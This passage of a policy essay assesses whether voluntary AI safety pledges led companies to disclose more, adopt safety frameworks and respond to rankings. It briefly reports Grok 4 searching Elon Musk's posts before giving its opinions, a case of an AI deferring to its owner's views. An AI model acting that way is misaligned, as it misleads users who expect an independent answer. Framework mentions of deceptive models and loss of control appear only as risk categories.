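The voluntary standard ISO 14001 had better results. It requires a facility to set up a system for managing its effects on the environment. Setting up the system and having an outside auditor check it cost roughly $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and facilities had to renew their certification through yearly audits. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified American facilities with more than 3,500 others. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of clean air rules, adjusting for its earlier record and for the kinds of facility that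 tend to join.

They estimated that joining cut the time in breach by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. Before statistical adjustment, certified facilities were in breach 11.4 per cent of the time and the rest 12.5 per cent, a gap of only 1.1 points. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the adjustment for which facilities chose to join.

The obvious difference between the programmes is the outside audit, which Potoski and Prakash thought probably stopped companies from shirking. They couldn't test this directly, and there are other possible explanations. Chemical companies had to adopt Responsible Care to belong to their trade association, whereas facilities chose ISO 14001 for its own sake. The two studies also measured different things, pollution in one and compliance with the law in the other. Prakash and Potoski later found in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*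 that ISO 14001 members polluted less on average too, but they did not claim in the 2005 study that a voluntary standard could replace law or would work where law was weaker.

America's nuclear industry went further after the accident at Three Mile Island, when plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its own members. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The institute has close ties to the industry's mutual insurer, and once got a plant owner's chief executive fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. King and Lenox noted that this regulator could punish plants and that government regulation had also reduced competition between them.

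Like the nuclear industry, AI has only a few companies that matter, which helps because they can watch each other closely and a disaster at one could bring strict rules on all of them. But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear plants did, and in 2023 they had no dedicated regulator and no equivalent of the public record of toxic emissions. Checking compliance is also harder than checking whether a factory has a management system, because there is no agreed test for whether a model is close to helping someone build a weapon. Nearly all the leading Western developers signed, so researchers have hardly any non-signatories to compare them with.

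The older cases are decent evidence that promises without outside checks tend to achieve little, but not that voluntary programmes always fail. They also suggest that a weak programme can improve. The chemical industry said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later concluded in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that programmes work when governments or campaigners can threaten members and someone impartial judges compliance.

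### The case for trying it first

Defenders of the pledges accepted much of this. Days after criticising the commitments, Nonnecke wrote in Tech Policy Press that they were a game changer, though she admitted it was easy to call them "too weak, too vague, and too late". The alternative in 2023 was to wait some time for any American law. The White House got its pledges within about three months of summoning the chief executives.

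They also thought it useful to try rules out before making them compulsory. Officials knew little about how to test a frontier model, and a bad law can be hard to repeal. Wang and colleagues point out that under a voluntary scheme, companies can try different methods, worry less about limiting their legal risk, and follow one approach across several countries. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) said that self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models but often becomes the foundation for other kinds of regulation.

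This is a good reason to start with a pledge but a much weaker reason to keep relying on one. A trial is useful only if someone records what happened, and the White House had set up no way to do that. Many sceptics would agree with Chris Painter of METR, who told Transformer that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that outside assessments "with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

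### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides could expect companies to publish policies, join forums and run more tests than in 2023, so none of that settles much. Their predictions differ on other points:

- When a promise starts to delay a product, sceptics expect the company to reinterpret or drop it. Defenders expect the public commitment to hold at least some of the time.
- Sceptics expect companies to settle on the cheapest reading of a vague promise. Defenders expect practice to make the wording more precise, as companies learn what works and others copy them.
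- If a company visibly breaks its word, sceptics expect it to lose very little. Defenders need customers, employees or officials to make it pay.
- Sceptics expect companies to keep control over who inspects their models and what the inspectors may publish. Defenders who see the pledges as a first step expect independent checks to follow.
- Sceptics expect companies to cite their promises as a reason not to legislate. Defenders expect lawmakers to copy the promises into law.

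## Did the pledges make companies disclose more?

The fullest evidence on the White House commitments comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored what all 16 signatories had published by 31 December 2024 against 30 yes-or-no questions. The average score was 53 per cent in the preprint and 52 in the version published in October 2025, which means that almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, the average signatory had left public evidence for about half of what it had promised. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. None of the others scored above IBM's 53, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

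### How a promise becomes a score

The sixth commitment, for example, was to publish reports on new models. Wang and colleagues split its wording into seven questions and tried to answer them for each company's flagship model. For OpenAI, that was o1, its reasoning model from late 2024.

| Did the company report the model's... | OpenAI's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| capabilities? | 1 | The release announcement described them |
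| limitations? | 0 | The system card covered many safety problems but not the model's limits in general |
| appropriate uses? | 0 | OpenAI's policies listed only prohibited uses |
| inappropriate uses? | 1 | The same policies |
| safety evaluations? | 1 | The system card included them |
| risks to society? | 1 | The system card covered weapons risks and effects on occupations |
| results in adversarial testing? | 1 | The system card gave results from outside testers |

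OpenAI got a point on five of the seven questions (71 per cent) and on 20 of the other 23, so it scored 25 out of 30 overall (83 per cent).

Some of these scores are debatable. A more generous scorer might, for instance, have given OpenAI the point for limitations. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, then settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

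Every question counts equally, so the promise to publish reports, which has seven questions, counts for more than three times as much as the promise on bug bounties, which has two. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 49 per cent and Microsoft would move narrowly ahead of Google. OpenAI would still come first and Apple last, so the broad pattern of results doesn't depend on the weighting.

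### What a zero means

The study's main limit is that it counts published evidence, and companies had promised to publish only under the sixth commitment. For the other seven, a zero can mean that the company broke its promise or that it kept it without saying so. Adobe, for example, said it had red-teamed its image generator Firefly, but got no point for internal red-teaming because it didn't make clear which risks it had tested for. A company may also have good reasons not to discuss its security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that companies that made public promises should be able to show some public evidence of keeping them.

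Some of the points were also very easy to get. Anthropic received full marks for watermarking because its models produced no sound or images. Palantir had built no frontier model that the researchers knew of, and the paper gives it zero for protecting model weights in one place and full marks in another.

The sixth commitment is the fairest test of whether companies disclosed what they said they would. The average score was 64 per cent. Only Anthropic got all seven points, and Apple got one.

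Disclosure varied widely across those seven questions. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Five (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) reported the results of adversarial testing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI did both. Amazon described its adversarial testing but not the results. Nvidia published safety results, but none on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

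In theory, disclosure leads managers to fix weaknesses because they would otherwise have to describe them in public, but most signatories could leave out their worst results. Even here, a zero doesn't prove a breach, because the promise applied only to new models above a certain level of capability, and several signatories may never have built one.

### Did signing make the difference?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. The first group's two extra months under the pledge can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41, probably for the same reason.

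The researchers also did not score the companies as they were before the pledge. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House commitments. Someone could still score the flagship models of early 2023 on the seven public reporting questions, using documents that are already public, and compare signatories with companies that never signed. This would take little work and would give better evidence of the pledge's effect than any score from 2024 alone.

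The pledge did lead some companies to report on what they were doing. Eight of the 16 had published or said something about how they were carrying out the commitments. Anthropic went furthest, with a web page that lists each of its promises and what it has done about them. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories after a year what they had done, six answered. Explicit public promises have the modest benefit of giving journalists something specific to ask about.

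Companies judged their own compliance. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues had already counted that material as public reporting. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems.

### What happened when someone asked

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to a record of disclosure over time. It scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 questions. Many go well beyond the pledges, such as where the training data came from and how much energy training used. Rishi Bommasani, who worked on both the index and the White House study, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

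| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' own searches | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from all 14 companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, searches for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

The first two editions used the same questions, so the rise between them is fairly easy to interpret. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* invited companies to submit reports that could include facts they had never made public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies released new information on 16.6 questions on average, which accounted for much of the improvement. Some companies also set up internal processes to handle the requests.

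The White House pledge was in force for both editions, so it can't easily explain the jump. The change in the later edition was that each company was asked 100 precise questions and had its answers published next to its rivals'. This suggests that many companies were willing to disclose more than they had under the pledge. But the extra facts were often harmless, such as how much computing power a model had needed or that a company had used no human workers to create its training data.

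The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The average could therefore have fallen from 58 to 41 even if the companies had hardly changed.

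Two companies' results are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not for its 2025 model, even though it ranked among the top companies in both score and improvement since 2023. Meta filed a report in both years and still lost 29 points, about half its score. Amazon lost only two points and Google six on the same new questions, so the stricter test can't fully explain Meta's drop.

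Participation fell as well, from 14 companies that wrote reports for the index in 2024 to seven in 2025. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted received no score, including six White House signatories: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia and Stability AI. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

By then, companies that had signed a pledge were not reliably more open than those that hadn't. IBM, which had signed both the White House and Seoul pledges, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. But the next two highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, had signed neither, and Elon Musk's xAI, which had signed at Seoul, tied for last place with a score of 14. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, and business customers may well ask for more documents.

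Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. If so, companies will disclose enough to avoid embarrassment but have little reason to disclose more.

### Late and missing model cards

In 2025, several leading developers also released models before publishing safety documents for them, or without publishing any. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. Before the card appeared, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already done safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Paying subscribers could already use the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking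 its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

Google has a decent defence under the White House text, which set no deadline. But a late model card doesn't help anyone who relied on the model in its first three weeks, when journalists and customers are most attentive.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 with no system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. That claim is at least defensible under both versions of the White House wording, since OpenAI's reasoning models were better at many hard problems, though GPT-4.1 was very good at coding. A month later, when the model reached ChatGPT, OpenAI published some of the model's safety results on a new web page. OpenAI may well have broken no promise, but only because the pledge let a company withhold the report on a widely used model by saying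 it was not the company's most capable.

xAI could not use that argument about Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world on its release on 9 July 2025. It had never signed the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had endorsed the same reporting as best practice. A model card appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised xAI publicly in the meantime, and one at Anthropic called the launch "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not release the results at the time.

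The criticism may have led xAI to publish the card sooner, or xAI may have been preparing it anyway. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. On 14 July, five days after the launch, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for several AI developers, including xAI and Google. The department must have chosen them earlier, so this doesn't prove that officials had considered the missing card and dismissed it. Still, xAI's contract is some evidence against the idea that companies will disclose for fear of losing business or official favour.

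### Chinese developers

Most Chinese developers signed none of these pledges, and they publish far less about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 specific models, only nine of which had results available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

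The numbers are not comparable, and even if they were, I would be wary of treating this as the missing comparison group and concluding that pledges work.

The count starts more than two years before the first pledge, when hardly anyone published such results, and nobody has counted Western releases in the same way. Two of the nine companies signed the Seoul commitments, Z.AI (then called Zhipu AI) in May 2024 and MiniMax in February 2025. Comparing their releases after those dates with the other seven companies' releases would be a much better test, but the reported totals don't separate the two groups.

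The Chinese companies may also have tested models privately. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a Chinese research institute that invites companies to submit models for safety assessment and issues certificates. As with the White House study, missing results are good evidence that companies didn't disclose any, but they only weakly suggest that no tests were run.

### The G7 questionnaires

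The G7 process asked companies to describe their practices in general instead of reporting on each model. When the OECD opened its questionnaire in February 2025, 13 companies promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies. Meta and xAI were not among them.

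OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports that spring, and 24 organisations had submitted one by late 2025, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university. Not all the reports came from companies that build advanced models. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) mentions advisory firms, research bodies and educational institutions among the participants.

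The questions include how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, governs itself and labels AI content, according to CADE. The OECD publishes the answers in full, and readers can search them by keyword, country and period. Readers can therefore compare how Google and OpenAI each describe their search for dangerous capabilities, which the White House pledge did not offer.

But organisations answer in prose, with no common scale. If one company wrote that it uses outside testers "where appropriate" and another that it uses them "regularly", a reader could not tell which does more testing. The reports also give little help to a customer choosing between two particular models. The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next review, so readers may become able to see whether a company's answers change from year to year.

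Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) concluded that filling in the questionnaire had helped companies internally as well as informing outsiders. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also says that participants reported internal benefits. Such benefits are plausible, because a company that has to describe its risk process may discover that two departments understand it differently. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from organisations that volunteered and were describing their own experience.

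### Did disclosure lead anyone to fix anything?

For disclosure to make models safer, somebody has to read what companies publish, find a problem and get the company to act. In July 2025, for example, users of Grok 4 could see the searches it ran while preparing an answer. Several users, including the programmer Simon Willison, noticed that when they asked for its opinion on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it looked up Elon Musk's posts on the subject. Within days xAI acknowledged the behaviour, changed the model's standing instructions and published the change.

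Meta had a similar experience that April, when it advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Meta noted in small print that the entry was an experimental version, and readers spotted that it was not the model Meta had released. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked far lower, and revised its rules.

In both cases, an outsider could check a specific fact in minutes and show it to others. No pledge had required xAI to display the searches, and Meta's small print concerned a ranking based on user votes. These cases show that disclosure can lead to a correction, but they are poor evidence that the pledges caused one.

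Safety results in model cards are much harder to use in this way. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a reader can't tell whether a model did well because it was capable or because it was trained on the questions. The information is also scattered across more sources than most customers will search. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), two researchers at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess what 13 developers disclosed about the effects of their models after release.

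After companies saw their draft scores from the transparency index in 2025, they clarified, corrected or updated their answers to about 19 questions each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. This is good evidence that companies respond when a named researcher gives them a deadline and ranks them publicly. But the corrections were to documents, so we can't tell from them whether any company changed a model.

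The case that the prospect of disclosure led companies to fix problems is therefore weak, though the most important effects would also be the hardest to see. If a manager delayed a launch to fix a flaw that would have looked bad in the system card, the published card would show only the better result. Companies could settle this by releasing dated drafts of their system cards along with their launch decisions, so that outsiders could see which problems staff fixed before publication and whether the prospect of publication contributed.

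## Did companies follow one another's safety policies?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. No pledge yet required any of this, although the British government had asked leading developers about such plans before Bletchley. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, which METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists in this order:

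| When | Companies |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| Between the Seoul summit and its deadline | Magic, Naver |
| Around the deadline of February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Nvidia |

The first three frameworks are consistent with the race to the top that Anthropic hoped for, since two of its closest rivals adopted the same kind of document within eight months. Magic, a small start-up, also seems to have had a policy before it signed the Seoul pledge. But imitation isn't the only possible explanation, because METR was publicly promoting the idea to the whole industry, and OpenAI may have been drafting its framework before it saw Anthropic's.

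Companies seem to have published the later frameworks more because of a deadline than because their rivals had published. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and had twelve to compare by March 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had watched rivals publish for well over a year before they did the same. Fear of being the only company without a framework may have helped, because a deadline makes it easy to identify who is late. But no other company joined METR's list between March and December 2025, so peer pressure apparently had little effect on those that had missed the deadline.

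Six signatories had published nothing by then: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung were partial cases, because IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.ai and its domestic rivals DeepSeek and Alibaba had all signed a separate set of Chinese safety commitments, but neither rival had published a framework either. If companies mainly watch their nearest competitors, Z.ai had little reason to publish one quickly.

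### Grades at the deadline

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly carried out every part of the Seoul promise on safety frameworks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project found vague thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several policies with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

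Its announcement did not include replies from the companies, and the grades are one small organisation's judgment. Still, Meta failed the check even though it had published a framework, so counting published frameworks overstates compliance. The wide range of grades also suggests that peer pressure had not yet brought the signatories close to a common standard.

### What the frameworks have in common

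METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that all describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, eight say when the company would halt development, and seven address how to test a model's full abilities.

Naver, Cohere and Nvidia are the three companies whose frameworks have no capability thresholds, although thresholds were central to the Seoul commitments. Cohere's framework deals mostly with risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and unlawful discrimination.

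The companies set very similar thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. OpenAI referred to "novice" actors with basic relevant training, and G42 to someone with only introductory experience in biology. One of Microsoft's two tests for its "high" risk level was whether a model could help someone with a scientific or technical education. The companies had evidently read each other's policies or consulted the same experts.

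Ideas may have spread between companies' safety policies through competition or through shared outside advice. METR publishes example drafts and offers to help companies that are considering a safety framework. Similar wording is therefore good evidence that ideas spread, but weak evidence that competition was the cause.

Since 2025, regulators have been another shared source of companies' policies. Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation by late 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic covered it too, in a second document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Both companies had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess, so the overlap doesn't show that one copied the other. Anthropic's new document also counts a risk as systemic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1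 billion in damage, nearly the same figures as in California's law.

Meta is a better example of a company that may have followed its peers. In late 2025 its framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 it published a longer one that also covered loss of control, meaning AI systems escaping human oversight, a risk several rivals had already addressed. Meta had declined to sign the European code, but California law by then required large developers to publish a framework, so the law may have prompted the change instead.

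### Good practices that did not spread

If companies were racing to the top, each would adopt the others' best practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the twelve companies were from doing so. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

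The researchers marked each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A zero meant that the framework did not mention the practice, and a 50 meant that it described a structured approach with important gaps. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". The researchers then averaged the marks, giving more weight to more important criteria.

The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, and xAI and Nvidia 16 each. The lowest scores were Magic's 11, Naver's 10 and Cohere's 8.

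Stelling and colleagues then built an imaginary company by taking the best mark that any of the twelve had earned on each criterion. It scored 51 per cent, almost three times the median. Every practice behind that score was already in some rival's public document, as these examples show:

| Practice | Best mark | Marks of other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A management committee for AI risk | G42, 90 | Meta 25, the other ten 0 |
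| An executive in charge of AI risk | Anthropic, 75 | G42 and Cohere 25, the other nine 0 |
| Tests at set intervals | Anthropic, 100 | Naver 90, seven companies 10 or less |
| Safe ways for staff to report breaches | Anthropic, 90 | Microsoft and xAI 75, OpenAI 25, the other eight 10 or less |
| Audits by outsiders | G42, 90 | Anthropic 75, OpenAI 50, Google DeepMind and Meta 10 |

None of these practices requires a scientific advance. Banks have long had risk officers and risk committees, and a company could appoint them within months. Yet the companies had copied one another least in governance, which had the widest gap of the four groups, with a median of 20 per cent against 75 per cent for the imaginary company.

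For analysing risk, the median was 17 per cent and the imaginary company reached only 28 per cent. Copying would help much less here because nobody has good methods yet for deciding how much risk from a model is acceptable. On a few criteria, companies had nothing to copy. For example, no framework promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

The leading companies could also have learned from smaller ones. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. But the smaller companies may have found strict rules easier to promise because their models were far from dangerous capabilities and they didn't expect to have to follow the rules soon.

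These scores have limits. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. They scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. Karnofsky could be right in his later view that companies will compete more over visible good practice than over wording, but this study would not detect it. The paper also gives slightly different governance scores in two places, such as 38 and 42 per cent for G42.

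The comparison with an imaginary best company also exaggerates how much companies failed to copy one another. If researchers gave twelve identical frameworks slightly different marks by chance, the best marks on each criterion would still add up to more than the median total. The 33-point gap is therefore decent evidence that good practices spread slowly, but its exact size isn't a reliable measure of how much companies ignored each other.

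A more direct test would score every dated version of every framework on the same criteria, to show who adopted each practice first and how long rivals took to follow. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions from Anthropic alone, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. SaferAI says it is keeping its method fixed so that others can track changes.

### The criticism of xAI

The clearest case of direct pressure between companies came when researchers at rival companies criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card. xAI published the card on 20 August 2025 and, on the same day, replaced its February draft safety framework with a final version.

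Stelling and colleagues show that xAI's final policy, from August, was weaker than its February draft in several ways. xAI had committed in the draft to have outside red teams test its safeguards, but in the final version it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and changed this to say that it "may" do so. The company removed some specific capability thresholds too, after Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

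This suggests that criticism from rivals works best on things that are easy to see. Anyone can check within a minute whether a model card exists, but noticing that "would" has become "may" requires comparing two long documents. xAI's internal schedule from before the launch would show whether the criticism led it to publish the card sooner, but the criticism did not stop the company from weakening its framework a few weeks later.

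xAI's final framework was worse than its rivals' in some respects, but it scored 75 per cent for protecting whistleblowers, three times OpenAI's mark. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessments, including a lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research.

### Grades as a source of pressure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a 35-question survey. They grouped this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling much more capable AI, governance, and information sharing.

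Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 points | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
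| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, which doesn't fit a race to the top. But the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert, so a lower grade doesn't prove that a company behaved worse than before.

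Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half of the companies had answered it, up from little or no interest at first. This response rate is weak evidence of pressure, because answering a survey takes some staff time but doesn't commit a company to anything. The institute has also had mixed success in getting replies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

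Answering the survey can affect how a company appears. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) said it was unclear how far Meta had put its framework into practice. By June 2026 Meta had returned the survey, and the institute recorded its framework as substantially implemented. The institute changed xAI's status from substantially implemented to in progress. It cannot verify what companies tell it, so these changes may reflect companies' reporting more than their actions.

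Whistleblowing policies are a better test, because publishing one takes little effort and anyone can check whether a company has done so. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) reported that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and only after journalists revealed that it restricted what staff could say about the company. A year later, Anthropic had published one too, but none of the other companies had. Being ranked may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, but if rankings had a strong influence, more companies would probably have taken such an easy step.

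Companies that lead a ranking don't always keep their place. Among the six companies scored in all three editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second. Some companies may respond to being ranked, but Meta and OpenAI evidently didn't respond enough to stay on top.

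### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the experts, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, are known for their concern about advanced AI. The institute says it chose the experts for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But its own views also affect the list of indicators, which includes whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

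Experts who are very worried about AI would probably give every company lower grades, but it is less obvious why they would favour Anthropic over Mistral. The institute currently keeps individual grades confidential. It could help settle this by publishing them without names, so that readers could check whether the order changes without the harshest graders. Anthropic and OpenAI also get the highest scores from SaferAI, but this is not fully independent support, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks.

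Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. Anyone can download its models' weights, so its business customers decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. Mistral told Axios that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models reduce this risk because outsiders can study them.

The objection is partly fair, because one indicator measures whether a company stops users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once they have the weights. But Mistral could publish a safety framework whether or not its models are open, and it promised at Seoul to do so. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both scored more than twice as many points as Mistral.

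Comparing Chinese and Western companies is also difficult because Chinese companies already face binding rules on AI and so rely less on voluntary self-governance, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in 2025. A low grade for not publishing a voluntary policy is therefore weaker evidence of how safely a Chinese company operates.

### Following one another down

Companies can also follow one another in weakening their safety policies. One of the institute's experts wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments.

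The dates only partly support the idea that Anthropic led the way. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework, which leaves room to adjust safeguards if competitors lack them, dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind had added a comparison with competitors by December 2025. Anthropic's retreat can't have caused either change. It may have influenced Meta's new framework and Google DeepMind's latest revision, which both came out in April 2026, but two months is a short time to rewrite a corporate policy.

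Anthropic may have been following others instead. Its May 2025 policy already contained a clause that made its duties depend on what its rivals do, as METR had suggested in 2023. This idea therefore spread in much the same way as the idea of a safety framework, and partly from the same source.

If companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what rivals already offer, safety standards can fall even when no company means to copy another. If company A releases a model with poor safeguards, company B's next model adds less risk by comparison, although B's model hasn't changed. B can then relax its own safeguards, which lowers the bar for company C. Stelling and colleagues warn of this, but they also cite the Frontier Model Forum's argument that fixed thresholds would put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with less protection.

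This is decent evidence that companies have made it easier to weaken their safety policies when rivals do, but weaker evidence that one company's changes led to another's. The experts quoted in the index infer that influence from the wording of the frameworks, and don't quote any company that said it weakened its policy because a rival had.

Company policies on military use, which the pledges did not cover, followed a similar pattern. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications and dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. Each reversal presumably made the next less embarrassing. But the companies were also responding to the same customer, the Pentagon, which was offering large contracts. They also did not all go equally far. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the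 contract.

Companies have also been quick to follow each other towards caution when doing so committed them to very little. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause too. All three would act only if other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

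More evidence about the companies' reasons should become available, because California's law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear explanations, whereas Anthropic explained its 2026 change at length. If companies start to cite their rivals in these justifications, it will be much easier to tell whether they are weakening their policies because others did or responding separately to the same pressures.

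## Did danger thresholds constrain training and release?

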